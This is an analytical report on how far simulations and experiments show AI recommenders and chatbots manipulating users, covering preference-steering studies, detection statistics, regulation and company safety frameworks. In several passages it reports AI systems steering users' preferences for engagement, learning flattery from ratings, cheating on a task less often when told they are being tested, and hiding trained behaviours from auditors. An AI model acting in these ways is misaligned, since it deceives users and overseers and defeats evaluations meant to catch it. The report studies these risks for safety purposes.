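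Getting attention is a serious problem for a political campaign, but much less so for the company that runs a popular chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people already talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, some of them about politics, and they start the conversations themselves. This objection is therefore weakest in the situation that the forecasting view is about, where people already use the system that might learn to steer them.

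Simon also separates persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deceiving them. By that standard, Hackenburg and colleagues mostly measured persuasion, so their results should not be read as a measure of how manipulative chatbots are. The distinction is less clear in practice, because their participants could inspect every claim but could not tell which ones were false.

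The evidence on how long the effects last is more reassuring. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of their participants again, most of them about ten months after the conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the fundraisers had any detectable effect on a new donation after four and a half months. Nobody knows whether having many conversations, as regular chatbot users do, would sustain the change or add to it.

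A system that is rewarded only while a user's opinions stay changed, as in Russell's account, would gain much less from an effect that mostly disappears within months. The fading matters less for a system rewarded for a purchase, a donation or a thumbs-up, because it gets the reward during the conversation or soon after and keeps it even if the user later reconsiders. The experiments on people therefore support forecasts about immediate influence more than forecasts about slowly reshaping what people want.

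There is little evidence about how often even immediate influence happens. The best figures from a deployed chatbot are still Anthropic's, and they don't show whether training on feedback was the cause. Forecasters now have strong evidence that chatbots can influence people, but they still lack a case in which a chatbot learned from real users' feedback to change what people believe or do and someone measured the effect on those people.

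## What a reassuring simulation leaves open

Direct evidence about deployed systems is scarce, so a company might test its recommender or chatbot on simulated users and report that it found no steering. That result is harder to interpret than a finding of steering. If one policy steers one simulated user, then steering is possible in that simulation. Proving it impossible would require ruling out every policy for every user, but the company's test covers only the policy that training happened to produce and the simulated users it included.

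Even a very small simulation can have too many possibilities to try them all. Kasirzadeh and Evans's news recommender chose between three sources thirty times, which allows 3³⁰, or about 206 trillion, different sequences of recommendations to one user. A mathematical proof can sometimes cover every sequence without running them all. For example, a calculation shows that polarising the strong-left user isn't worthwhile for the recommender if each opposing article has only a 2% effect. But that proof covers only users who react that way, and a real reader might react more strongly.

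### A penalty for changing users' tastes

The 2022 study by Carroll and colleagues, which Russell cites as evidence that recommenders manipulate people, also has a reassuring result. When they trained a recommender in a way meant to discourage it from changing users' preferences, it largely stopped changing them.

Each simulated user has a preference, represented as a direction on a circle. An item earns positive engagement if it points roughly the same way and negative engagement if it points the opposite way. All the users start with preferences near 130°. They choose more consistently when their preferences are near 80° or 270°, and a recommender can get more engagement from consistent users, so it has an incentive to shift their preferences towards one of those points. It can do this because users' preferences drift towards ones they expect the recommender to satisfy.

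Apart from the formula that links preferences to choices, Carroll and colleagues gave their method only what a real company would see, namely the lists it offered and the items people picked. They trained a neural network on 7,500 records of ten interactions each. The network estimates how likely each possible preference u is, and the formula turns that estimate into a prediction:

P(next choice) = Σᵤ P(choice | u, list offered) × P(u | lists and choices so far).

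Training the network to predict the choices users made improves its estimate of u. To forecast a new recommender's effect, the researchers have the recommender offer a list. They then draw a choice from the network's prediction, add the list and the choice to the record, and repeat. On records not used in training, the network estimated preferences almost as accurately as an exact calculation that used the true preference dynamics.

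Carroll and colleagues did not try to define a harmful change of taste. Instead they picked two "safe shifts" that they were willing to trust, namely no change at all and the change that would follow from random recommendations. The new reward at each step is

xᵀu + xᵀu₀ + xᵀv,

where x is the item the user picks, u is their current preference, u₀ is their original one, and v is the one they would have developed under random recommendations. An ordinary recommender maximises only the first term. The other two reduce what the system gains from an item that appeals to users only because the system has changed them.

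The table gives the average total for each term over an interaction, with small differences due to rounding.

| Recommender | Engagement, current preferences | Same items, original preferences | Same items, preferences under random recommendations | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
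| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement by moving users' preferences far from where they started and gathering them in one region of the circle. The content users ended up consuming was worth nothing to them by their original preferences. With the penalty, their preferences stayed much closer to both safe shifts.

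The penalised recommender got 30% less engagement than the long-horizon recommender without the penalty, and 8% less than the short-sighted one. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss as slight, but a company would probably not see a 30% loss that way. The penalised recommender's choices also suited users' original preferences better than their current ones, so it may have been holding people to tastes they had begun to leave behind.

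### What the penalty does and does not establish

The experiment is good evidence that the penalty works in this simulation, because the same learning method steered users strongly without it. Carroll and colleagues also rehearsed, on a small scale, how the method would be used on people. They trained recommenders entirely on the neural network's imitation of the simulated users, then tested them on the simulated users themselves. The penalised recommender scored 15.52 on the sum and the unpenalised one 3.36, so the penalty still helped when the recommenders were tested on the users the network had imitated.

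But that population was a set of formulas, and the network had learned from thousands of its records. Carroll and colleagues say they cannot guarantee that the results would hold for real users, whose tastes may also change because their beliefs about the world change. They expect that modeling such users would require much more data and more varied data.

The sum is also a weak measure of safety, because it is the same quantity that the penalised recommenders were optimising. This matters little in the simulation, because the researchers could plot where every preference went and little else about a user could change. A real recommender could keep a person's tastes close to the safe shifts while making them angrier or giving them false beliefs, and neither change would show up in the sum.

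A real person's current preferences may already reflect earlier recommendations, as in the YouTube experiment with bots. Carroll and colleagues propose a second network to infer earlier preferences from later choices, but nobody can check its estimates against what a real person once wanted.

### A learner that misses the strategy

A system that never finds a way to increase its reward by steering users will look the same in a test as one that has no incentive to steer them. The short-sighted recommender without the penalty pushed users in the same direction as the long-horizon one, but much less. A company that tested only the short-sighted version might have approved the reward and later used it to train a system that plans ahead.

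Weak learners can also behave in ways that are hard to explain. The penalty was meant to improve safety at the expense of engagement, but it raised the short-sighted recommender's engagement from 5.71 to 6.20. Carroll and colleagues call the behaviour of such systems under the penalty "somewhat arbitrary" because the systems pursue a long-term goal one step at a time.

Even the long-horizon recommenders had few ways to steer users. To make training easier, the researchers let them choose from only six kinds of list, and each interaction lasted ten rounds. A commercial recommender picks from a huge catalogue and may serve the same person for years, so it could find strategies that were unavailable in the simulation. Similarly, Williams and colleagues found no extra harm when they trained chatbots on longer conversations, but that training was unstable, which may be why.

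### Vulnerable people missing from the sample

If 2% of users are vulnerable to some kind of steering, about 13% of tests with 100 randomly drawn users will include none of them (0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13). Those tests would find no steering even if the system steered every vulnerable user it met.

A larger test can put a ceiling on the rate. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, gives the standard formula. After n independent trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate at confidence level c is

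1 − (1 − c)^(1/n).

If 150 trials show no manipulation, the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 2%. At any higher rate, all 150 trials would be clean less than 5% of the time. Lowering the bound to 1% takes 299 clean trials, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995.

The formula requires the trials to be independent. Ten conversations with each of 15 simulated characters make 150 conversations, but if a character who resists the system once will always resist it, they count as only 15 independent trials, and the bound is 18%.

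The formula also holds only if the trials come from the population in question. Even 150,000 clean conversations can't show how a system behaves with people in crisis if the simulator leaves them out. Huang cites Chen's finding that simulated customers differ less between groups than real customers do, which would make unusual people especially likely to be left out. The simulated users in Carroll and colleagues' study all started with nearly the same preference, so the study's clean result covers an even narrower population.

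Researchers can do better by deliberately simulating vulnerable users. If all 150 users in a test that finds no manipulation are vulnerable, the 2% bound applies to vulnerable users alone. If vulnerable users make up 2% of the public, the bound falls to 0.04% of all users, or 40,000 people on a service with 100 million users. But researchers must know what makes people vulnerable and which cues a system might use to recognise them. In Williams and colleagues' experiments, a favourite colour was enough for the system to recognise vulnerable users.

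Clean results can be strong evidence when the behaviour would be fairly common. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares two hypotheses about how often a model produces harmful output, with one rate twice the other. If the rates are 1% and 0.5%, 520 trials with no harmful output cut the odds on the higher rate to about a fourteenth of their earlier value. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 520 trials cut the odds only to 77% of their earlier value. Steering aimed at a small minority is closer to the second case, unless researchers find a way to test that minority directly.

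### Steering that the measure misses

Because the users were simulated, Carroll and colleagues could compare their network's estimates of preference shifts with the truth. The estimates made the recommenders that steered users look better than they were. The long-horizon recommender without the penalty had a true sum of 6.33, but the network's estimate was 8.91. For the version trained on imitation users, the true sum was 3.36 and the estimate was 7.17. The estimates for the penalised recommenders were close but slightly too low.

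This is probably because the network was trained on users' behaviour under other recommenders. A system that changes users' behaviour a lot produces histories unlike any in the training data, so the estimates are least reliable for the systems that most need checking. If a company had set a pass mark of 7, the worst recommender in the study would have passed. The network still ranked both penalised recommenders above both unpenalised ones, so comparing a system's score with that of a safer alternative is more reliable than judging the score alone, at least in this environment.

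Harmful behaviour in chatbots can go undetected in the same way. The sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks missed it in the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained. A measure that scores each reply separately may also miss influence that builds up over a conversation.

### Models that recognise a test

A language model might be able to tell a simulated user from a person, whereas a recommender that receives only click data cannot. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models sometimes consider whether they are in a test and change their behaviour when they know someone is monitoring them.

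One recent model seems to cheat less when told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a programming task with a tempting shortcut, which the model took in 34% of runs. This fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line explaining that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. The experiment used a single task, took a couple of days and measured cheating rather than manipulation, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

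Recognizing a test does not always make a model look safer. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models handled warnings and restrictions in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it the test's correct purpose or a false one moved the results substantially, in opposite directions. The gap between tests and real work was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

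*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), which examines AISI's July 2026 incident, describes two ways a model's beliefs about its surroundings can skew a test. A model that thinks its surroundings are simulated may misbehave more than it would in reality, so the test overstates the danger. The test can also understate the danger, because a model may behave better than usual if it realises that someone is testing its alignment. A chatbot that notices an implausibly patient customer could conclude either that nobody can get hurt or that someone is testing it.

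Companies can avoid part of the problem by also looking at real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests and adversarial audits. For steering, this would mean checking whether a chatbot treats simulated users the same way it treats comparable people in ordinary conversations.

### When a clean result is informative

A clean result is worth most when the test usually catches systems that steer and seldom accuses systems that don't. Let q₁ be the chance that the test flags a system of the first kind and q₀ the chance that it flags one of the second. As Kaur shows, a clean result multiplies the odds that the system steers by

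(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

If q₁ is 0.9 and q₀ is 0.1, one clean result cuts the odds to a ninth of what they were. With a fixed list of prompts, where the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it would take about 4,400 clean results to get the same evidence. If q₁ and q₀ are both 0.9, a clean result doesn't change the odds. This could happen in a test whose simulated users are far too easy to persuade, because it would flag almost every system.

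Researchers can estimate q₁ by planting the behaviour and seeing whether the test finds it. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 language models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, emotional bonding or deferring to users, and then to avoid admitting it. An AI investigator chatted with each model and could make ten guesses about what was hidden. It was right in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and 58.0% with the best additional tool.

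The investigator found the habit of deferring to users in 17 of 64 runs with ordinary chat, and in 41 of 64 runs with summaries of conversations from a separate auditing program. Suppose that it never reports the habit in a model that lacks it, and that someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that a chatbot has been trained to defer. If one run doesn't find the habit, the chance that the chatbot has been trained to defer is still 42% with ordinary chat, or 26% with the summaries.

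These catch rates may not carry over to steering that a chatbot learns from users' ratings. Sheshadri and colleagues found that success varied greatly with how they had planted the behaviour. Models trained on documents describing their own behaviour were easier to expose than models trained on examples of it. A closer check would be to train one copy of a chatbot on simulated users who reward flattery, as Williams and colleagues did, and confirm that the test flags that copy before relying on the test to clear another.

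The same check shows whether the learner is strong enough to find a manipulative strategy. Carroll and colleagues' unpenalised recommender provides this check, because it found the steering strategy and their plots showed it. Their study does not meet the remaining condition, because it does not compare the simulated users' responses with those of real people.

Many comparisons of simulated and real users would not show whether the two are equally easy to manipulate. Annotators who read transcripts for *PersonaForge* (2026), a method of simulating users, could tell simulated users from real ones only 51.6% of the time, no better than chance. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares the two on eight dimensions, including emotion, knowledge and spelling errors, but not on how users change under influence. A simulated user could do well on both comparisons and still be much harder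 to flatter than a person.

Researchers could make a more relevant comparison by exposing consenting people and simulated users to the same mild influence, such as a week of recommendations slanted towards cooking videos, and measuring how far each group's choices moved. Matching choices would be encouraging but not conclusive because, as Carroll and colleagues point out, different preferences can produce the same choices. Researchers also couldn't ethically run this comparison for the most serious harms, such as a chatbot encouraging someone in crisis to hurt themselves. For those, they would have to rely on indirect evidence, such as records of how people in crisis have responded to existing chatbots.

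## How false alarms and false reassurance should change the claims

A simulation result can justify precautions without justifying the claim that a product manipulates people. The likelihood of manipulation depends only on the evidence, but what a company should do about it also depends on how much harm a false alarm or false reassurance would do. Philosophers disagree about whether those harms should also affect what scientists assert.

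### How much a simulation should change the estimate

Suppose a company plans to train a chatbot on its users' ratings and simulates the training first. If the simulation shows steering, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the finished product would manipulate at least one in a thousand users, the threshold used here for calling a product manipulative. The rates in this example are assumed, because nobody has measured them. Say that the chance is 20% before anyone runs the simulation. The simulated users are gullible and nobody has compared them with people, so the simulation shows steering for 95% of manipulative products and 80% of the others. Out of 1,000 such products, 200 would be manipulative, and 190 of these would show steering in the simulation. So would 640 of the other 800. Of the 830 products that show steering, 190 would be manipulative, so the result raises the estimate only from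 20% to about 23%.

Suppose researchers check the simulated users against people and remove most of the weaknesses that people don't share. The simulation then shows steering for 80% of the products that would manipulate users and 10% of those that would not. Of 240 alarming results, 160 come from manipulative products and 80 are false alarms, so the estimated chance that an alarming result is correct rises to about 67%.

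A clean result on the unchecked simulator lowers the estimate to about 6%, since 10 manipulative products and 160 harmless ones would pass. This is almost as reassuring as a clean result on the checked simulator, because a system that doesn't steer even very gullible users probably won't steer anyone else. But this estimate assumes that the unchecked simulator misses only 5% of manipulative products. A weak learner, or simulated users who object when a chatbot endorses their mistakes, could make it miss many more. If it missed 20%, manipulative and harmless products would pass equally often, and the estimate would stay at 20%.

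The starting estimate matters too:

| Estimate before | Unchecked simulator, steering | Unchecked simulator, no steering | Checked simulator, steering | Checked simulator, no steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6% | 1% | 30% | 1% |
| 20% | 23% | 6% | 67% | 5% |
| 50% | 54% | 20% | 89% | 18% |

Two people whose starting estimates are 5% and 50% will move to 6% and 54% after seeing steering on the unchecked simulator. Both have reasoned correctly and they disagree as much as before, which may partly explain why the dispute over these experiments has lasted. The starting estimate should also differ between kinds of manipulation, because the studies of real ratings support a much higher figure for general flattery than for singling out vulnerable users.

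Selective reporting weakens the evidence from even a good test. If a research group tries five independent simulators, each as good as the checked one, and publishes only a result that shows steering, there is a 41% chance that it could publish such a result about a harmless product (1 − 0.9⁵). The paper therefore raises the estimated chance that the product is manipulative to 38% instead of 67%. If a company runs five tests and publishes only a clean result, a manipulative product would pass at least one of them 67% of the time, so the published result lowers the estimate only to 14%.

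### When a precaution is worth taking

Precautions range from logging conversations to cancelling a release. Let p be the probability that the product would manipulate people. If the company takes a precaution that turns out to be unnecessary, it pays C_false alarm. If it skips one that was necessary, the cost is C_miss. Skipping the precaution has an expected cost of p × C_miss, and taking it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_false alarm. The precaution is therefore the better choice when

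p > C_false alarm / (C_false alarm + C_miss).

If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a precaution is justified when the chance of manipulation is above 1/11, or about 9%. An estimate of 23% is well above that, even though the product is probably harmless. Across 100 products with a 23% chance each, always taking the precaution would lead to about 77 false alarms, while never taking it would lead to about 23 misses, which are as bad as 230 false alarms. But a forecast that any given one of these products will manipulate people would be wrong about three times in four.

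But the starting estimate of 20% was already above the threshold, so the alarming result from the unchecked simulator shouldn't change what the company does. Only a clean result could lead it to drop the precaution, by lowering the estimate to 6%. That figure assumes the simulator misses 5% of manipulative products, but nobody has measured the miss rate. If it were 8%, a clean result would leave the estimate right at the threshold.

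How probable manipulation must be before a company should act depends on the precaution. Logging conversations so that staff can look for manipulation takes little effort, and if missing manipulation would be a hundred times worse than logging needlessly, logging is worth doing at any probability above about 1%. Needlessly withdrawing a product that millions of people find useful might do as much harm as leaving a manipulative one in use, and then the threshold is 50%. A company that estimates the probability at 23% has good reason to log and investigate, but not to withdraw the product.

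The probability of harm needed to justify a precaution also depends on how well the precaution works. Suppose taking the precaution means losing 1 unit and the harm would mean losing 11. If the harm would occur, skipping a fully effective precaution loses a net 10. If the precaution prevents only half the harm, skipping it loses 5.5 − 1 = 4.5, and the threshold doubles to about 18%. This is a realistic worry because the filters that Williams and colleagues tried often left the harmful behaviour in place.

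The same arithmetic shows how useful a comparison with people is. In this example, 20 of 100 products would manipulate users, and a miss again counts as ten units of loss and a false alarm as one. The table compares taking the precaution for every product with taking it only when a simulation shows steering.

| Rule | Unnecessary precautions | Manipulative products missed | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
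| Always take the precaution | 80 | 0 | 80 |
| Follow the unchecked simulator | 64 | 1 | 74 |
| Follow the checked simulator | 8 | 4 | 48 |

Checking the simulator against people greatly reduces the total loss from errors, almost entirely by avoiding unnecessary precautions. But the checked simulator misses four manipulative products, while the unchecked one misses one. If a miss were thirty times as bad as a false alarm, always taking the precaution would be the best of the three rules, with a loss of 80 units, compared with 94 for the unchecked simulator and 128 for the checked one. Anyone who cares mainly about the people harmed by a miss may therefore prefer to use the unchecked simulator, or to skip testing and always take the precaution.

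### Who pays for each mistake

A false alarm can deprive users of something they value. *PRISM-X* found that people preferred the chatbots trained on ratings, so a company that stopped using ratings might make its product worse for nearly everyone. Researchers who investigate a problem that doesn't exist also have less time for real ones.

False alarms also damage credibility. Suppose regulators act on 80% of warnings, but only 50% after a public warning turns out to be wrong. If there is a one-in-five chance of a real problem later, which would do a harm of 10 if ignored, the lost attention adds 0.2 × 0.3 × 10 = 0.6 to the harm of the false alarm, and the threshold rises from 9% to about 14%. This added harm comes from the public warning. A company that quietly logs more conversations and finds nothing loses little credibility, as does a researcher who put the chance of manipulation at one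 in four, but someone who announced that the product would manipulate people loses more.

Most of the harm from false reassurance falls on a few people. Suppose a precaution makes a chatbot slightly less pleasant for 100 million users, a loss worth ten cents each, while skipping it would harm two million vulnerable users by an average of $50. The totals are $10 million and $100 million, which gives the ratio of ten to one. But some of the two million could be harmed far more than the average. If a few of them died by suicide, many people would refuse to weigh those deaths against ten-cent losses, and would want a rule that protects vulnerable users even at a higher total cost.

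The company itself loses revenue and engineering time when it takes an unnecessary precaution, but a user whom the chatbot harms may never complain or sue. If only a tenth of the harm from a miss falls on the company, the two mistakes are equally bad for it and its threshold is 50%. At a probability of 23%, the precaution would then be worth taking for society but not for the company. This is an argument for outside rules even if the company estimates the probability honestly.

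Some mistakes are also harder to discover than others. If a company removes ratings from training because of a false alarm, it may never learn that they would have done no harm. A missed harm might show up once people use the model, as it did with the GPT-4o update, but one that affects only a small minority could also go unnoticed indefinitely. A limited release with close monitoring can help reveal both kinds of mistake, provided the company looks specifically at vulnerable users.

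### Whether the cost of mistakes should affect what scientists accept

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that scientists have to consider how bad a mistake would be when they decide whether to accept a hypothesis. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so they have to judge how much evidence is enough. In Rudner's example, accepting that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient requires much more confidence than accepting that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective, because people could die if the claim about the drug is wrong. Philosophers call the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis inductive risk.

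Richard Jeffrey replied in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956) that scientists should report the probabilities of hypotheses rather than accept or reject them, and leave decisions to the people who face the consequences. One hypothesis can matter to many decisions, and being wrong can do more harm in some than in others. A batch of polio vaccine might go to children or to animals, and a scientist who simply declares it safe can't have used the right standard of evidence for both.

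Jeffrey's advice fits simulated manipulation well. The same 23% matters to a company deciding whether to log conversations, a regulator considering a ban and a clinic deciding whether to recommend the chatbot to patients in crisis, but each has a different threshold for acting. None of them can apply its threshold if a researcher reports only that the chatbot "is manipulative" or "is safe".

Rudner had anticipated this reply. A scientist who states that the probability is 23% has to accept that figure as right, and that is also a hypothesis that could be wrong. In the example, someone had to decide that the simulator flags 80% of harmless products. Had they chosen 60%, the estimate would have been 28%. A researcher can't remove judgement from the inputs, but can partly answer Rudner by publishing a range and the assumptions behind it. It would also help to report how much more often the simulation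 shows steering for manipulative products than for harmless ones, since readers could then combine that ratio with their own starting estimates.

Heather Douglas extended Rudner's argument in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointing out that scientists make such choices long before they reach a conclusion. One of her examples is a study of rats exposed to dioxin, a toxic chemical. Pathologists examined the same slides of the rats' livers on several occasions and counted different numbers of tumours. Counting doubtful slides as tumours makes a false alarm more likely and false reassurance less likely.

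Researchers who test AI systems for manipulation also have to choose between risking more false alarms and risking more missed effects. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) report Google DeepMind's experiments on 10,101 people. When the researchers compared experimental conditions and countries, they used stricter statistical standards to allow for the number of tests, which reduces false alarms but makes real differences easier to miss. When they looked for links between particular manipulative tactics and changes of mind, they left out that correction because they wanted to find potentially meaningful effects. Without it, one test in twenty would look significant on average even if none of the effects were real. Both choices are defensible, and Akbulut and colleagues disclose them, so readers can allow for them.

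Douglas does not think values should replace evidence. The severity of harm to a person in crisis is a reason to demand stronger evidence before calling a chatbot safe, but not a reason to think the chatbot is more likely to cause that harm. Similarly, the drawbacks of delaying a popular product have no bearing on whether it manipulates people.

Jeffrey's advice is better for scientific papers, because a probability stated with its assumptions is useful to more people than a verdict. Rudner and Douglas are right that following this advice doesn't make a paper free of value judgements. Their argument matters most for short public statements, where there may be no room for a probability and the writer has to choose between "can", "may" and "will". If the writer means that something happened in a simulation, "can" is almost certainly correct, but readers may take it as a warning about a product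 they use. Adding the two words "in simulation" prevents much of this misunderstanding.

### The burden of proof

Each side in this dispute says the other has to prove its case. Sceptics ask for evidence that deployed systems change people's preferences, and Liu and colleagues argue that their null results strengthen that demand. Others would treat AI products more like medicines, which manufacturers have to show are safe before selling them.

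Anyone who claims that a system manipulates people, or that it doesn't, should supply evidence, and an estimate of 23% supports neither claim. But a company has to decide whether to release the product before either side has proved its case. The threshold for that decision depends on how much worse a miss would be than a false alarm. Where a miss is much worse, the threshold favours precaution even though nobody has proved harm.

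No test could prove that a product never manipulates anyone, so a more practical rule would require the company to produce specific evidence, such as the results of a test that can detect planted manipulation, or a comparison of its chatbot with one trained without ratings. Outsiders can seldom produce this evidence themselves, so they have some reason to become more suspicious if a company declines to run a cheap, informative test. They have much less reason if the test would have been expensive or unreliable.

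### What the EU's rules require

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act has banned harmful manipulation using AI since 2 February 2025. Two days later, the European Commission adopted non-binding guidelines on how it interprets the Act's prohibitions, according to Radel-Cormann of the European Audiovisual Observatory. The law firm Freshfields adds that each case needs its own assessment and that the EU's Court of Justice has final authority on interpretation.

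*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* sets out three main conditions for the ban to apply. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The techniques must have the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The practice must also cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

A simulation can help to show that a system has learned a deceptive technique. It is weaker evidence that the system distorts behaviour, because showing that requires knowing how real people respond, and it is weaker still as evidence of significant harm. The words "reasonably likely" let a regulator act on a forecast before people get hurt, but they don't set a minimum probability. Courts would have to decide whether a 23% chance of significant harm is enough.

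Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban requires intent, which matters for systems that learn to steer users without being asked to. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reads the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) reads the guidance as banning purposefully manipulative techniques only when the system's provider or deployer intends significant harm. On that reading, a company whose chatbot had learned from ratings to encourage addicts might escape the ban, because the company only wanted satisfied users. The ban's phrase "the objective or the effect" fits the Forum's reading better, because a system can have an effect that nobody intended.

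Rewarding engagement does not by itself break the law. *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox, says the Commission lists AI companions designed to increase engagement among its examples of systems unlikely to cause significant harm, as long as they don't use manipulative or deceptive practices. Advertising that uses AI to personalise content isn't inherently manipulative. An incentive diagram showing that a product gains from changing its users would therefore be far from enough to prove a violation.

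Akbulut and colleagues point out that the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models, like the Act, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. This makes it hard to test a model before release, because an ethical experiment can't cause its participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues instead measured smaller outcomes, such as signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment. A developer who relies on such experiments still has to argue that these outcomes indicate the kind of harm the law covers.

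### Google DeepMind's threshold and tests

Some AI companies set their own standards. Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September of that year, and the 17 April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) still labels it "exploratory". A model reaches the threshold if it can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, to a degree that would reasonably result in additional harm on a severe scale.

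To leave a margin for error, the company sets an "alert threshold" below the main one, and a model that reaches it gets a closer assessment. If a model reaches the main threshold, the company must judge the remaining risk acceptable before releasing it to outsiders. A safety case, which is a structured argument that the system is safe enough to use, has to support that judgment. If a model reaches neither threshold, the risk counts as acceptable under the framework.

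Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) adds a rule for uncertain cases. When the evidence can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, the company labels it accordingly and applies safeguards. This lets the company take precautions without claiming that the model is dangerous.

In the report's tests with simulated users, one chatbot plays a person making a decision and Gemini 3 Pro talks to it, sometimes with instructions to persuade and a list of manipulative tactics it may use. These conversations, together with transcripts from an experiment on people, show how often the model uses manipulative tactics. To find out whether the tactics work, Google DeepMind recruited 610 people. Some talked to a chatbot while others read flashcards with arguments, and researchers compared how far the two groups changed their opinions and whether they would donate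 or sign a petition. The decision about the threshold rests mainly on this experiment.

In the simulated conversations, Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, even without instructions to persuade. But the company found no significant difference in how well the two models changed people's minds, and concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the threshold. A rule based on the simulations alone might have raised an alarm.

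The larger study by Akbulut and colleagues, which also tested Gemini 3 Pro, gives some support for relying on tests with real people. In conversations about public policy, 30.3% of the model's replies contained manipulative tactics when it was told to use them, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a hidden goal. Yet telling the model to use these tactics was no more effective at changing people's views on policy. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's views, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. Manipulative tactics were also more common in simulated conversations than in real ones, which could also contribute to a false alarm.

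The experiments on people can still give false reassurance. The company reports 421 people for the persuasion condition as a whole. Even if that many talked to each model, a study would often miss a difference of less than about 10 percentage points in the share of people who changed their minds. The participants in the 610-person study lived in the UK, and Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India usually differed from those in the UK and the US. They also found that success in one domain, such as finance, didn't predict success in another, such as health. They suggest that future work should study highly personalised techniques aimed at vulnerable people.

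Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) reports a maximum odds ratio of 3.6 for changes of belief, the same as for Gemini 3 Pro and below the alert threshold. The odds of changing one's mind were therefore up to 3.6 times as high with the model as without AI, which is a large effect. If 20% of people changed their minds after reading flashcards, for example, about 47% would do so after talking to the model. The model card gives no figure for the alert threshold, so a reader can't tell how close the model came or judge whether the threshold is sensible. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, makes the related criticism that the framework relies on the company's own judgement with limited external accountability.

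A more basic limit is that the framework treats harmful manipulation as misuse, in which somebody uses a model to manipulate others, so the tests tell the model what to persuade people of. A chatbot that had learned from ratings to encourage a few vulnerable users might be no better than usual at changing minds, and stay far below the threshold. Passing the test is therefore little evidence that a model doesn't steer users as the models in the simulations did, although Google has other safety practices that might catch this.

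A model's willingness to manipulate is separate from its skill at manipulation. In August 2025 the research organisation FAR.AI released a test of whether models agree to persuade people on topics from cake to terrorist recruitment. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that many leading models complied with requests to persuade others to commit crimes, although they almost always refused to help with a crime directly. In a later round, GPT and Claude models improved and Gemini models got worse. A company that measured only its model's persuasiveness would miss such a change.

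Developers have continued to test for manipulation through 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (April 2026) includes harmful manipulation among the capabilities the company assesses. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a separate assessment of it, with independent external testing.

### Matching the wording to the evidence

The table gives the strongest claim that each kind of evidence supports on its own. Several kinds together can support a stronger claim if they concern the same system and the same form of influence.

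| Evidence | Strongest claim it permits | Wording that would overstate it |
|---|---|---|
| An incentive diagram with a calculation | This objective rewards steering if users react as assumed | This product steers its users |
| Steering in a simulation that nobody has checked against people | This training method can learn to steer users who react this way | Systems trained on ratings manipulate people |
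| Less steering once researchers remove the incentive | The incentive caused part of the change in this simulation | Incentives are changing the tastes of real users |
| Steering that carries over to independently built simulators | The strategy doesn't depend on one simulator's quirks | The strategy will work on people |
| Steering in a simulator whose users respond to this influence as people do | Similar people would probably be susceptible, with a stated probability and its assumptions | The product will manipulate the public |
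| Higher ratings from real users for flattering replies | These users reward flattery | Training on their ratings will produce a manipulative chatbot |
| The same model trained with and without real ratings | Training on these ratings made this model more flattering | The model has learned to target vulnerable people |
| An experiment in which a chatbot follows instructions to persuade | The chatbot can change these people's minds when told to | The chatbot learned from its users to manipulate them |
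| A randomised change to a live feed | This feed changed these opinions over this period | The algorithm changed people's opinions to get more clicks |
| No steering in an unchecked simulation | This system didn't steer these simulated users | The system is safe |
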